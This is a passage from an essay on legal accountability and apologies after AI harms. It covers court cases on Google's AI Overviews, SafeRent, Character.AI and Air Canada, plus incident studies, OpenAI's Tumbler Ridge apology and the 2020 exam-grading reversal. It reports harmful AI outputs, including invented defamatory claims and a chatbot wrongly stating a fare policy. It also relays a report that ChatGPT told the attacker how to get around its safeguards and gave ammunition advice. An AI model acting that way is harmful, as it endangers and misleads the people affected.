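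Checking the linked sources may not work well. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that 91% of the overviews' answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. Users who followed the links would often have been unable to confirm a correct answer.

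The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. It is an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and it awards no damages. This kind of claim did not require the publishers to prove fault. Because the publishers had complained, the judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check should start only after a complaint. Google plans to appeal and describes the case as one of "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026).

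Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume seller complained about AI-generated content on imitation scents. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the judges thought users understand an overview as a summary of other people's pages and that the operator only provides the technical framework. Grünecker prefers this approach, partly because treating every answer as the provider's own could lead providers to suppress too much. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on direct liability and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but the Berlin ruling does not fit that pattern. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will consider the question in the appeal from Hamm.

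The Munich reasoning seems stronger where the AI has invented something. If an overview accurately summarised a defamatory page, the victim could sue the page's author, and it would be more reasonable to treat Google as an intermediary. When the false statement does not appear on any page, the victim has no other author to sue. The Munich judges relied on this point, noting that victims would otherwise lack proper legal protection whenever the falsehood was not obvious.

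### "It only recommends"

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher that covered about 69% of her rent. The property manager, Metropolitan, used a screening service from SafeRent Solutions, which scored applicants from 200 to 800 to predict how they would perform as tenants. Her score was too low, and when she offered references, Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. She eventually found a flat that cost $200 a month more.

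Louis and another applicant, Monica Douglas, sued, alleging that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, although the voucher guaranteed the landlord much of the rent. They also cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. With those differences, a system built on credit history would tend to reject Black and Hispanic applicants more often, even if nobody intended it to.

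In its motion to dismiss, SafeRent Solutions (2022) argued that it "does not make housing decisions; housing providers do". Landlords set their own minimum scores and could treat low scorers differently, for instance by asking for a bigger deposit. The company argued that fair housing law therefore did not apply to it. Douglas's experience gave this argument some support, because a different landlord rejected her but accepted her on appeal.

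The judge disagreed, pointing out that the Fair Housing Act's ban on making housing unavailable because of race is not limited to people who make housing decisions (Kelley, 2023, *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*). The company's description also conflicted with the applicants' allegations that landlords chose a cut-off without knowing how SafeRent calculated the score, could not change the algorithm and relied on the result. If that was true, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision.

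At that stage Kelley had to assume that the allegations were true, and evidence can change the outcome. Six days earlier, in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, another federal judge, Bryant (2023), had ruled after a trial on a different screening product from the same company, under its former name. Bryant found for the company on the Fair Housing Act claims because the plaintiffs had not proved that it made housing unavailable. Saying that a product only recommends can therefore be a good defence if the person receiving the recommendation really decides.

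SafeRent settled for $2.2 million in 2024, so no court decided whether its score discriminated (Law360, *Louis et al v. SAFERENT SOLUTIONS, LLC et al*). The settlement also required SafeRent to change its screening, and the plaintiffs' lawyers, Cohen Milstein, describe those changes as a baseline for the whole industry.

The same reasoning would count against the hospital at least as much as against the company that made the sepsis model, because the hospital wrote the protocol that used the company's score and made patients with low scores wait four hours.

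### "It is speech"

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Hers was the first of several lawsuits by families, whose claims, according to Fortune (2026), included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability.

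Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case under the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. In a passage quoted by the think tank AEI, the company argued that courts have consistently thrown out negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly caused a minor's suicide. It added that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech. This defence doesn't depend on blaming the user, and it would protect the company even if it had been careless.

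Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of the case. In a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage". She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, according to MTSU, a university that runs a free-speech centre. She dismissed one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, but let claims against Google over its alleged part in developing the technology go ahead.

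Conway also treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's complaints concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction is useful because a missing age check, for example, does not express an idea.

Free-speech lawyers were unimpressed by the court's First Amendment analysis. The campaign group FIRE calls it cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and points out that American law has protected other media from similar claims for decades. The law professor Eric Goldman thought the court was visibly uncomfortable with the question. But his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* also raises a difficulty for the company, whose own First Amendment role is unclear if it is neither the listener nor the publisher.

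No higher court resolved this. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The Munich judges considered a version of the same argument. They accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression but gave it little weight, because an algorithm produced the overview and it did not express anybody's conviction. A company will also find it awkward to claim protection for expressing a statement that it disowns elsewhere in its case. The users' right to read is harder to dismiss, since a government free to penalise what chatbots write about politics would have considerable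 power over what people learn.

### "The system acted on its own"

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later said the airline did not allow this, and Air Canada refused a refund.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called the argument "remarkable", and Khan (2024) quoted the word in the headline *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*.

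Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page (McMillan, *A Word of Caution*). The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Air Canada had also pointed out that another page gave the correct policy. Rivers answered that customers don't need to check one part of a website against another, a point Business Law Today highlights. The Munich court later gave Google a similar answer.

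Lawyers often cite *Moffatt*, but it has limited authority. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and McMillan notes that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Barry Sookman's blog post "Moffatt v. Air Canada" (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

Blaming the system contradicts the claim that technology is neutral, though companies often use the two together. A system that is only a tool makes no choices and cannot take the blame, while one that does make choices is not comparable to a knife. A company might sincerely hold either view, but one that switches between them is looking for whichever answer frees it from responsibility.

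A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. Matthias's lift manufacturer could plead that nobody could have predicted the executive's missed meeting, but not that the lift acted autonomously. Some lawyers would go further and treat an AI agent like an employee, whose employer is liable for their mistakes.

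### What the defence gets right

The strongest precedent for the neutrality defence is *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to tape films and programmes from television. The United States Supreme Court ruled by five to four that Sony was not liable for its customers' infringements. Most owners taped programmes to watch them later, which the Court considered lawful, and some broadcasters did not object. Fred Rogers, the children's television presenter, had testified that he was happy for families to tape his programme.

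The Court held that a company may sell copying equipment if the equipment is capable of substantial uses that do not infringe copyright. Otherwise film studios could have stopped millions of people from using a machine lawfully because others used it unlawfully.

*Sony* is a copyright case and does not govern injuries, but its reasoning suits general-purpose AI well. A language model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. If developers were liable for every fraud, they might have to stop their models from writing letters or monitor customers closely. People also misuse these systems deliberately and sometimes work hard to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI has argued in one lawsuit that the user had broken its terms. A person who uses an AI system to commit a crime should not be able to shift the blame to the companies that supplied it.

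But showing that a product has lawful uses only answers complaints about unlawful ones. If a Betamax had caught fire, it would not have helped Sony to show that most people used it to record the news. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about fares, people searched for the Munich publisher, and landlords ordered SafeRent's scores. All of them were using the products as intended, so none of these cases involved the kind of misuse at issue in *Sony*.

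### Foreseeability and control

Whether the defence is sound or evasive depends mostly on whether the company could have expected this kind of harm and whether it could have done something about it without giving up much of the technology's lawful use.

As with the dog in the playground, foreseeing the kind of harm is enough. If roughly one overview in eleven is wrong, Google can expect some of the wrong ones to defame a business, and after 2 February it knew of one that had. Misuse also becomes easier to foresee over time. A developer may have a good excuse when somebody first finds a way past its safeguards, but a poor one after the trick has circulated for a year.

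Foreseeability isn't enough by itself. Sony must have known that some customers would infringe copyright, but it lacked control over them, and the Court noted that its only contact with them came at the moment of sale. Most chatbot developers run the system on their own computers and can examine what people ask, change how it responds overnight and close accounts. *Sony* therefore offers them less protection than it first appears to. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anybody run and alter a copy, are closer to Sony's position because they lose most of their control on the day of release. They still controlled what they tested and released, so their accountability depends much more on what they could have foreseen by then.

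The SafeRent case also involved several parties. SafeRent could have taken the voucher into account, and the landlord could have read the references. Each could answer for what it could have changed, though how much each should pay is a separate problem.

What a claimant must prove also depends on the remedy. The Munich court needed to find little more than that the company had control, because a court can order a company to stop something if the company is able to stop it. A negligence claim for damages also requires that the harm was foreseeable. A company might therefore have a good defence against paying damages for the first false statement but no defence against an order to prevent the next one.

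In the hospital case, the company's engineers knew about the flaw and could have made the software display a warning, so "the nurse decides" is an evasion. Suppose instead that the hospital had run short of beds and used the sepsis score to choose which patients to send home, a use the company had never suggested and had ruled out in the manual. The company would then have a strong defence, at least until it learned that other hospitals were doing the same.

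## Apologies and public statements

When an AI system harms someone, the people responsible most often respond with a public statement, which may be an apology, an excuse or a flat denial. Compensation is much rarer, at least in cases that reach the press.

### How often companies do more than talk

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Sijia Xiao and colleagues counted the responses to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a collection of AI failures and controversies that volunteers compile mainly from news articles. Three researchers read the incident summaries and noted what people had done after the harm. They found 671 incidents that had led to something tangible, such as a refund or a redesign, and used a random sample of 200 of these to define ten kinds of response. They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to check every incident for all ten.

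| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Start of a lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, ban, criminal charge or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
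| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

An incident can appear in several rows. Xiao and colleagues also report that 15% of incidents led to a "remedy", but that figure includes fines and dismissals. Fines generally go to regulators, so the 6% for compensation is a better guide to how often anyone harmed received money.

The 51% covers every kind of public statement, not only apologies. After a lawsuit over a crash, for example, Tesla released vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault. The startup Moodbeam, which critics accused of monitoring employees' emotions, defended its product as a way to support people working from home. Xiao and colleagues don't count apologies separately, but they describe many apologies as vague and lacking follow-through. AI companies made statements in 489 incidents, changed a design in 109 and paid compensation in 53.

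To check the language model, the researchers labelled 200 cases themselves, 20 for each kind of response. The model's labels matched theirs 87% of the time on whether a response had occurred and 79% of the time on who had made it. Human coders agreed with one another 93% and 90% of the time. The model was right in 16 of the 20 compensation cases. Because it found compensation in only 65 incidents, that error rate makes the 6% a rough figure.

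Relying on news articles probably exaggerates how much more common statements are than compensation. Journalists routinely ask a company for comment, so its statement goes on record within days. A settlement may come years later, after coverage has ended, and its terms may be secret, as they were in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies. Press coverage also favours prominent cases. Still, statements were about eight times as common as compensation, and missing settlements seem unlikely to account for the whole difference.

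Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for official responses from developers and owners, a stricter standard than a comment. They studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a similar collection whose editors began tagging such responses in 2023. By March 2025 the editors had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, but the researchers found that 97% of these reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many described how victims, parents or legislators had reacted, and others quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator. Only five were official responses that the developer or owner had volunteered.

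In their quoted responses, organizations often blamed someone else. When the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented names, it said its supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. After a sepsis model made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

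The official responses were more gracious but gave little more information. Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had started posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot, which had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, was "missing the mark", but did not quite apologise. Richards and colleagues found that these companies promised to learn from the incidents without explaining what they had learned or would do differently.

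The database gives little support for the idea that companies respond more readily when they are clearly responsible. A single company was both developer and owner in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. The identity of the victim may matter more. When Microsoft harmed another organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month, but it responded to the people Tay insulted with a blog post. This comparison covers very few cases, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

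The two studies give very different totals because Xiao and colleagues counted any public comment, while the database's editors looked for official ones and only started in 2023. Both results fit the idea that companies usually comment if asked but rarely volunteer an explanation. A journalist can be a forum in Bovens's sense, but a weak one, because the company can stop replying.

### What a full apology contains

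In *Apologies and Law* (2024), Jennifer Robbennolt, a psychologist and law professor, reviews research on apologies from several disciplines, including work by the philosopher Nick Smith. In her account, a good apology describes the wrong and the harm it caused, admits fault and expresses regret. It may also promise reform and come with compensation or other redress. She notes that many apologies lack these last two elements, though both strongly affect how well an apology works.

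In the hospital case, the company could cover all five elements in a letter to the patient. It would explain that its software scored a missing blood test as normal, admit that its engineers knew the software did this and should have put a warning on the screen, and say that it is sorry. It would also promise to give every hospital the warning by the end of the month and to pay for the patient's dialysis. The patient needs the facts to know what the company is sorry for, and without the admission the company would be offering sympathy but not accepting responsibility.

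The admission matters to the victim partly as a sign of how the offender will behave in future. In a passage quoted in Robbennolt's *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), the psychologists Steven Scher and John Darley argue that people who accept responsibility show that they know which norm they broke, and so can avoid breaking it again. An apology can also help both sides agree on a record of what happened, a point Robbennolt credits to Smith.

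A company has no feelings of its own, so its regret is harder to assess than a person's. The patient can compare the company's account of the facts with the hospital's records, and see whether the warning appears and the money arrives. Nobody can check in the same way whether a company is sorry, so its apology depends more than a person's does on the other four elements.

Most bad apologies fail because the speaker doesn't properly admit fault. The speaker adds an excuse ("I'm sorry, but"), makes the apology conditional ("I'm sorry if") or regrets that the other person has a problem. Robbennolt's best example is a person who apologised "for the conduct that it was alleged that I did". Organisations avoid admissions even when a regulator asks for them. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission decided to require more admissions from the companies it settled with. Robbennolt and Verity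 Winship found that only about 3% of the cases it filed ended in a settlement with an admission, and even fewer settlements contained an apology.

Even a complete and sincere admission leaves most of the victim's loss in place. Apologies can make people feel much better, and Robbennolt cites experiments in which they reduced anger and even muscle tension, but a patient left needing dialysis still needs it after an apology. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm that wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud and demanded the money back, and thousands of children were taken into care. The government and the country's high court both apologised, but neither apology repaid the families or gave back the time that parents and children had spent apart. Only redress reduces the loss itself. The UN General Assembly lists five forms of reparation, and an apology is only one part of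 one of them, satisfaction.

### Tumbler Ridge

The most prominent apology for an AI harm so far concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's safety system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations involving gun violence. Employees reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account.

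On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the attacker's account without alerting the police, and that the attacker had a second account. It said that its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for reporting an account to the police, and that it learned of the second account only after the police named the attacker. Later in February Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, said that the company had strengthened its rules and would now refer such an account to the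 police.

In early March the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, announced that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to apologise. Altman did so seven weeks later, in a letter dated 23 April: "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account". He wrote that he, Eby and the town's mayor had agreed that the community needed time to grieve. Eby shared the letter online and called the apology necessary, yet "grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families".

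The table compares the letter, as the Canadian news channel CP24 quoted it, with the five elements of a full apology.

| Element | What Altman wrote | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | OpenAI banned the account in June and did not alert the police | Partial: the conversations remained secret |
| Admission of fault | He was sorry that "we" had not alerted the police | Partial: he did not call this a mistake or a breach of duty |
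| Regret | Condolences, and an acknowledgement that words could never be enough | Full |
| Reform | A commitment to work with governments to prevent similar tragedies | Partial: he gave no specific measures |
| Redress | Nothing | Missing |

The score for reform is a little harsh, because OpenAI gave specifics elsewhere. According to Canada's AI minister, Altman agreed to set up a point of contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and to direct people in crisis to local services. The company has also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. Keeping these promises would address both of its known failures, not calling the police and missing the second account. But OpenAI would still decide which conversations to report to police. Eby has asked the federal government to set a standard threshold for all AI companies, which would take part of that decision away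 from them.

O'Leary arguably came closer to admitting fault than Altman did, since she implied that the old threshold had been too high. That isn't quite an admission of carelessness, because a company can improve a rule that was reasonable at the time. Altman did not make clear in his letter whether he thought OpenAI had done anything wrong.

### From the letter to the courts

By the time Altman wrote, Maya Gebala's mother had already sued. Van Rootselaar had shot Maya, who was 12, three times, and she was still in hospital in late April. Six more families later sued. OpenAI entered mediation. CP24's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports Eby's claim that the company walked away, which he called disgraceful. OpenAI did not immediately respond, so the claim rests on Eby's word. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that same week that OpenAI would "continue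 to engage in good faith".

In September, staff and students who had been at the school filed 30 more lawsuits, as Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. British Columbia filed its own suit later that month. By mid-November, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits, including one from the local school district, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

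The plaintiffs make two main allegations, neither tested in court. The first is that OpenAI should have called the police. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The province alleges that the company's leaders refused and that one phone call could have prevented the shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold. The two sides therefore disagree about both what the reviewers concluded and what the company should have done.

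The second allegation, made by Maya Gebala's mother, is that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar guidance on carrying out the attack. The American magazine *Mother Jones*, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot's replies to Van Rootselaar included instructions for getting around its safeguards and advice on an ammunition device.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental health care, gun laws and schools, and most of the witnesses and records were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They also had a financial reason to keep the cases there, because under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some families could recover little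 more than funeral costs.

On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the lawsuits on two further grounds. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, a defence similar to the one Character Technologies used. It also argued that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argued that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied that neither ChatGPT nor any of the defendants is a licensed psychotherapist.

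The free-speech argument fits the complaint about ChatGPT's replies better than the complaint that OpenAI didn't call the police, since a decision not to call doesn't express an idea. On the second complaint, OpenAI has to argue that it had no duty to call. It has a serious case, because the law seldom requires people to prevent crimes by others, and a low threshold would send the police to many users who were only writing fiction or venting their anger. But OpenAI was hardly an ordinary bystander, since it had built a system to find dangerous accounts, employed people to review them and set its own rule for when to call.

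OpenAI can be sorry that it did not call and still deny, without contradicting itself, that the law required it to. People often regret not doing things they had no legal duty to do. The families could still reasonably feel that the company's lawyers took back part of its chief executive's apology.

The families also had to wait for the facts, because OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history and asked the court to keep the records sealed. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP's continuing investigation and an American statute on stored communications. Judge Corley rejected these arguments on 3 December, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons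 and explosives, which the two sides must discuss further.

The court has ruled on who may read the conversations but not on whether OpenAI was negligent. The families will probably learn more about what happened through the ruling than they did from Altman's letter. For now, redress also depends on the lawsuits. If British Columbia wins, it plans to spend the money on the community, including a new school to replace the one where the shooting took place.

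### Whether apologising makes a settlement likelier

Lawyers have traditionally advised clients not to apologise, because a plaintiff can use an apology in court as an admission of guilt. Robbennolt's experiments suggest that lawyers who give this advice overlook how injured people react to apologies.

In Robbennolt's 2003 experiments, participants read about an accident and a settlement offer. Some read a partial apology, in which the other party was sorry about the injury, and others read a full one, which also accepted the blame but had fewer than the five elements above. She also varied whether the law would let the injured person use the apology as evidence. According to a published reply, *Apology Within a Moral Dialectic*, she concluded that apologies admitting fault make settlement more likely whether or not the law protects them. Both parts of that result are useful because legislators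 often assume that people will discount an apology that carries no legal risk, or that nobody will offer one that does.

A follow-up, Robbennolt's *Apologies and Settlement Levers* (2006), looked at why this happens. Apologies improved people's view of the offender and changed their negotiating figures, such as the amount they hoped for and the least they would accept. A later summary by the Illinois News Bureau describes a survey of more than 550 people in which apologies generally reduced financial demands. Accepting fault had more effect than expressing sympathy.

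Lawyers react to apologies differently from the people they represent. When Robbennolt asked American lawyers to assess an apology made to their client, they raised their estimate of a fair settlement, presumably because they saw the apology as evidence. An apology may therefore soften the injured person but encourage their lawyer to seek more money. Since most people in a serious case have a lawyer, this could cancel some of the benefit of apologising.

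The participants were also imagining their injuries. None had lost a child or received an apology from a company whose lawyers were contesting their claim. Robbennolt's review mentions research on sexual harassment in which apologies helped less when the allegations were more serious. This evidence does not establish that a franker letter from Altman would have settled the Tumbler Ridge cases.

Hospitals provide evidence from real disputes. Some American hospitals run "communication and resolution programs", in which staff tell patients when something has gone wrong, investigate it and explain what they find. If the care was substandard, the hospital apologises and offers compensation. Case studies have mostly found that claims, legal costs and the time taken to resolve a case either fell or stayed the same. This suggests that admitting fault need not be ruinous, although Robbennolt cautions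 that rigorous evaluation is still at an early stage.

Many American states have laws that stop plaintiffs from using apologies as evidence in court, but most of these laws protect only the expression of sympathy. In California, for instance, if a driver says "I'm sorry you were hurt. I was using my cell phone" after an accident, the injured person can use only the second sentence as evidence. Colorado went further in 2003 and also protected health workers' admissions of fault.

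Altman's sentence does not fit neatly into either of California's two categories. He expressed sorrow about a specific omission, which is more than sympathy, but did not say that the omission was wrong. It is also unclear whether a law about accidents would cover a public letter about a shooting. The sentence probably gave the plaintiffs little new evidence, because OpenAI had already acknowledged that it did not call the police, and the dispute is over whether it should have.

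Legal scholars disagreed about apology laws from the start. Lee Taft argued that an apology loses its moral content when the speaker risks nothing by making it. Jonathan Cohen saw that danger but thought most people would prefer an apology made without risk to none.

*Why do apology laws fail* (2021) cites several studies, including one by McMichael and colleagues from 2019, as evidence that the laws have reduced out-of-court settlements and increased the number of cases that go to trial. Legislators had expected defendants to apologise more often and more plaintiffs to settle.

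Robbennolt's experiments don't necessarily contradict this, because they measured how people react to an apology that admits fault. Most of the laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so they encourage doctors to offer this weaker kind of apology. A doctor who apologises without explaining what happened may alert a patient to a mistake they had not suspected, giving them a reason to sue and no offer to consider. The hospital programmes avoid this problem by combining the apology with an investigation and, where the care was poor, with money. If that is why they do better, a company that wants its apology to prevent a lawsuit should admit fault and offer to pay, the two parts its lawyers are most likely to remove.

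## Withdrawing the system

An apology doesn't protect the next person the system might hurt. If the company in the hospital case apologised to the patient but left the sepsis model running, another late blood test could lead to another injury. Withdrawing the system is the obvious way to prevent that, but few of the incidents in the AIAAIC repository ended in a withdrawal.

"Withdrawal" can mean several different actions, and each leaves some of the harm in place.

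| Action | In the hospital case | Harm it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a feature | The hospital hides the score for a few weeks | New errors during the pause | The flaw itself, and all past errors |
| Recalling a product | The company tells every hospital to stop using this version | The same error elsewhere | Copies whose owners ignore the notice, and past injuries |
| Retiring a system | The hospital gives up the model for good | All future errors by this system | Past decisions, and routines that staff built around the score |
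| Reversing past decisions | Staff recheck every patient whose low score relied on a missing test | Continuing effects of old errors | Anything nobody can undo, such as kidney damage |
| Deleting a model | The company destroys the model and its copies | Reuse in another product | Money the company has already earned from it |

Most of these actions protect people the system has not yet affected. People it has already harmed gain most from a reversal of past decisions, which is rare. The 2024 study *The Fall of an Algorithm* found that most owners who dropped an algorithm after using it never reconsidered the decisions they had made with it. British exam boards did reconsider theirs in 2020, so their case is a good test of how much a reversal can put right.

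### The 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the UK's governments closed schools because of the pandemic and cancelled that summer's exams, including A levels, which largely determine who gets into which university. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, had to find another way to award grades, and the education secretary wanted the grades to be broadly in line with those of previous years.

Teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the estimates. Roughly, a school's past results determined how many of each grade it should get, and the ranking determined who got them. An outstanding student at a school with weak past results could therefore lose a top grade. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias, argues that it was reasonable to correct for schools whose teachers tend to overestimate,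 but unfair to tie students' grades so closely to their school's history, because a grade should reflect what the individual has achieved.

The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades in England and raised only 2.26%, according to Tes, a British education magazine. Most changes were by one grade. Students protested, and on 17 August, four days after the results, Ofqual gave in and said every student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020), Taylor admitted that the approach had "caused real anguish and damaged public confidence" and said Ofqual was extremely sorry.

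Universities had already filled many of their places. The admissions service, UCAS (2020), reported that 160,000 students in England had received higher A-level grades, and that about 15,000 of them now met the conditions of a first-choice university that had rejected them. *Most applicants secure university places after A-level U-turn* (Times Higher Education, 2020) reported that by September 87% of those 15,000 had a place at their first-choice or back-up university, and fewer than 1,500 still had no place anywhere. UCAS later cautiously estimated that the change of policy had led around 1,000 extra students to defer their places.

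The reversal therefore seems to have repaired most of the measurable damage in England. It came within days, and teachers had already supplied alternative grades. Few organisations that withdraw a system have either advantage. Times Higher Education's *IELTS test provider fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026) reports that between August 2023 and September 2025, automated marking produced wrong results in nearly 100,000 IELTS tests, which universities use to check applicants' English. The marking software may have been much simpler than what people now call AI, but correcting its decisions poses the same problem. IELTS apologised and offered refunds and resits, according to FE Week, a newspaper for colleges, but a resit in 2025 would have done little for somebody who had lost a university place in 2023.

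### What the reversal left in Bangladesh

Students in more than 160 countries take A levels. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of the algorithmic grading in Bangladesh, where entering a single subject cost about $574. From July 2021 they interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, nearly all of them twice, and had 103 informal conversations. Participants recalled the events in the first round of interviews. In the second, the researchers introduced the idea of an "algorithmic imprint", meaning effects that persist after an algorithm is removed, and asked participants to reflect on it.

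The paper describes the algorithm as Ofqual's, but most of the students were candidates of Cambridge International, a British exam board with its own model. In a letter to students on 5 August, Cambridge International (2020) said it would combine teachers' predicted grades and rankings with each school's results from the previous three years and worldwide results from 2019. Tes reported that the board changed nearly half of the predicted grades, mostly downwards. After protests, the board promised on 17 August that no student would get a grade below the one predicted.

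The grades of all 33 students then rose or stayed the same, but the algorithm had partly shaped the predicted grades too. Cambridge needed a ranking without ties to run its model, so teachers had to separate students they considered equally good. Nobody regraded the students after the withdrawal. All the teachers told Ehsan and colleagues that they would have graded differently without having to rank, and participants often spoke of "the ghost of the algorithm".

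The boards had also asked for records that many Bangladeshi schools did not keep, because students there study mostly in the last month or two before an exam. Schools improvised by setting mock exams, and some students were told to work through five to ten years of past papers. Teachers usually mark mocks harshly to make students work harder, and many assumed that the model would allow for this and raise the grades. If a teacher submitted a harsh grade for that reason, withdrawing the model did not correct it. Ehsan and colleagues do not estimate how often this happened, but it would be a real loss for the students affected, hidden by the overall rise in grades.

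The grading also damaged relations between teachers and students. On results day students could not reach the boards in Britain, so they blamed their teachers, one of whom had 83 missed calls in two hours. The teachers had become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a model they had never seen. Many students later apologised, but the teachers stayed angry with the boards, which had paid them nothing for the extra work. Students liked their new grades but still felt that the boards had treated them unjustly.

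These interviews are good evidence of how the grading worked in schools and how people felt about it, but weaker evidence of how much distress the algorithm caused, because the pandemic and cancelled exams would have upset people anyway. The interviewers also explained the idea of an imprint before asking about it, which may have encouraged participants to find one.

Wong and Rieder (2025), who did no new fieldwork, use the case in *After Harm* to argue that neither switching off a system nor reversing its decisions is enough. They object that both responses treat harm as a transaction, in which an organisation cancels its mistake and perhaps pays the difference. Drawing on Walker's account of moral repair, they argue that those responsible should also have clearly accepted responsibility, apologised publicly to students and teachers, dealt with them directly, reaffirmed the importance of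 fair grading and promised that nothing similar would happen again.

In England, Taylor apologised. When an MP at a UK Parliament hearing summed up Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv", he replied that Ofqual fully accepted its share of responsibility. Cambridge International did much less in Bangladesh. When it announced the reversal, it thanked schools for their patience but did not apologise or mention an algorithm. Wong and Rieder suggest that the wider community should take on the work of repair when nobody can tell who was responsible. That hardly applies here, because Cambridge's chief executive had signed the letter explaining the system.

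### How a withdrawal can hinder accountability

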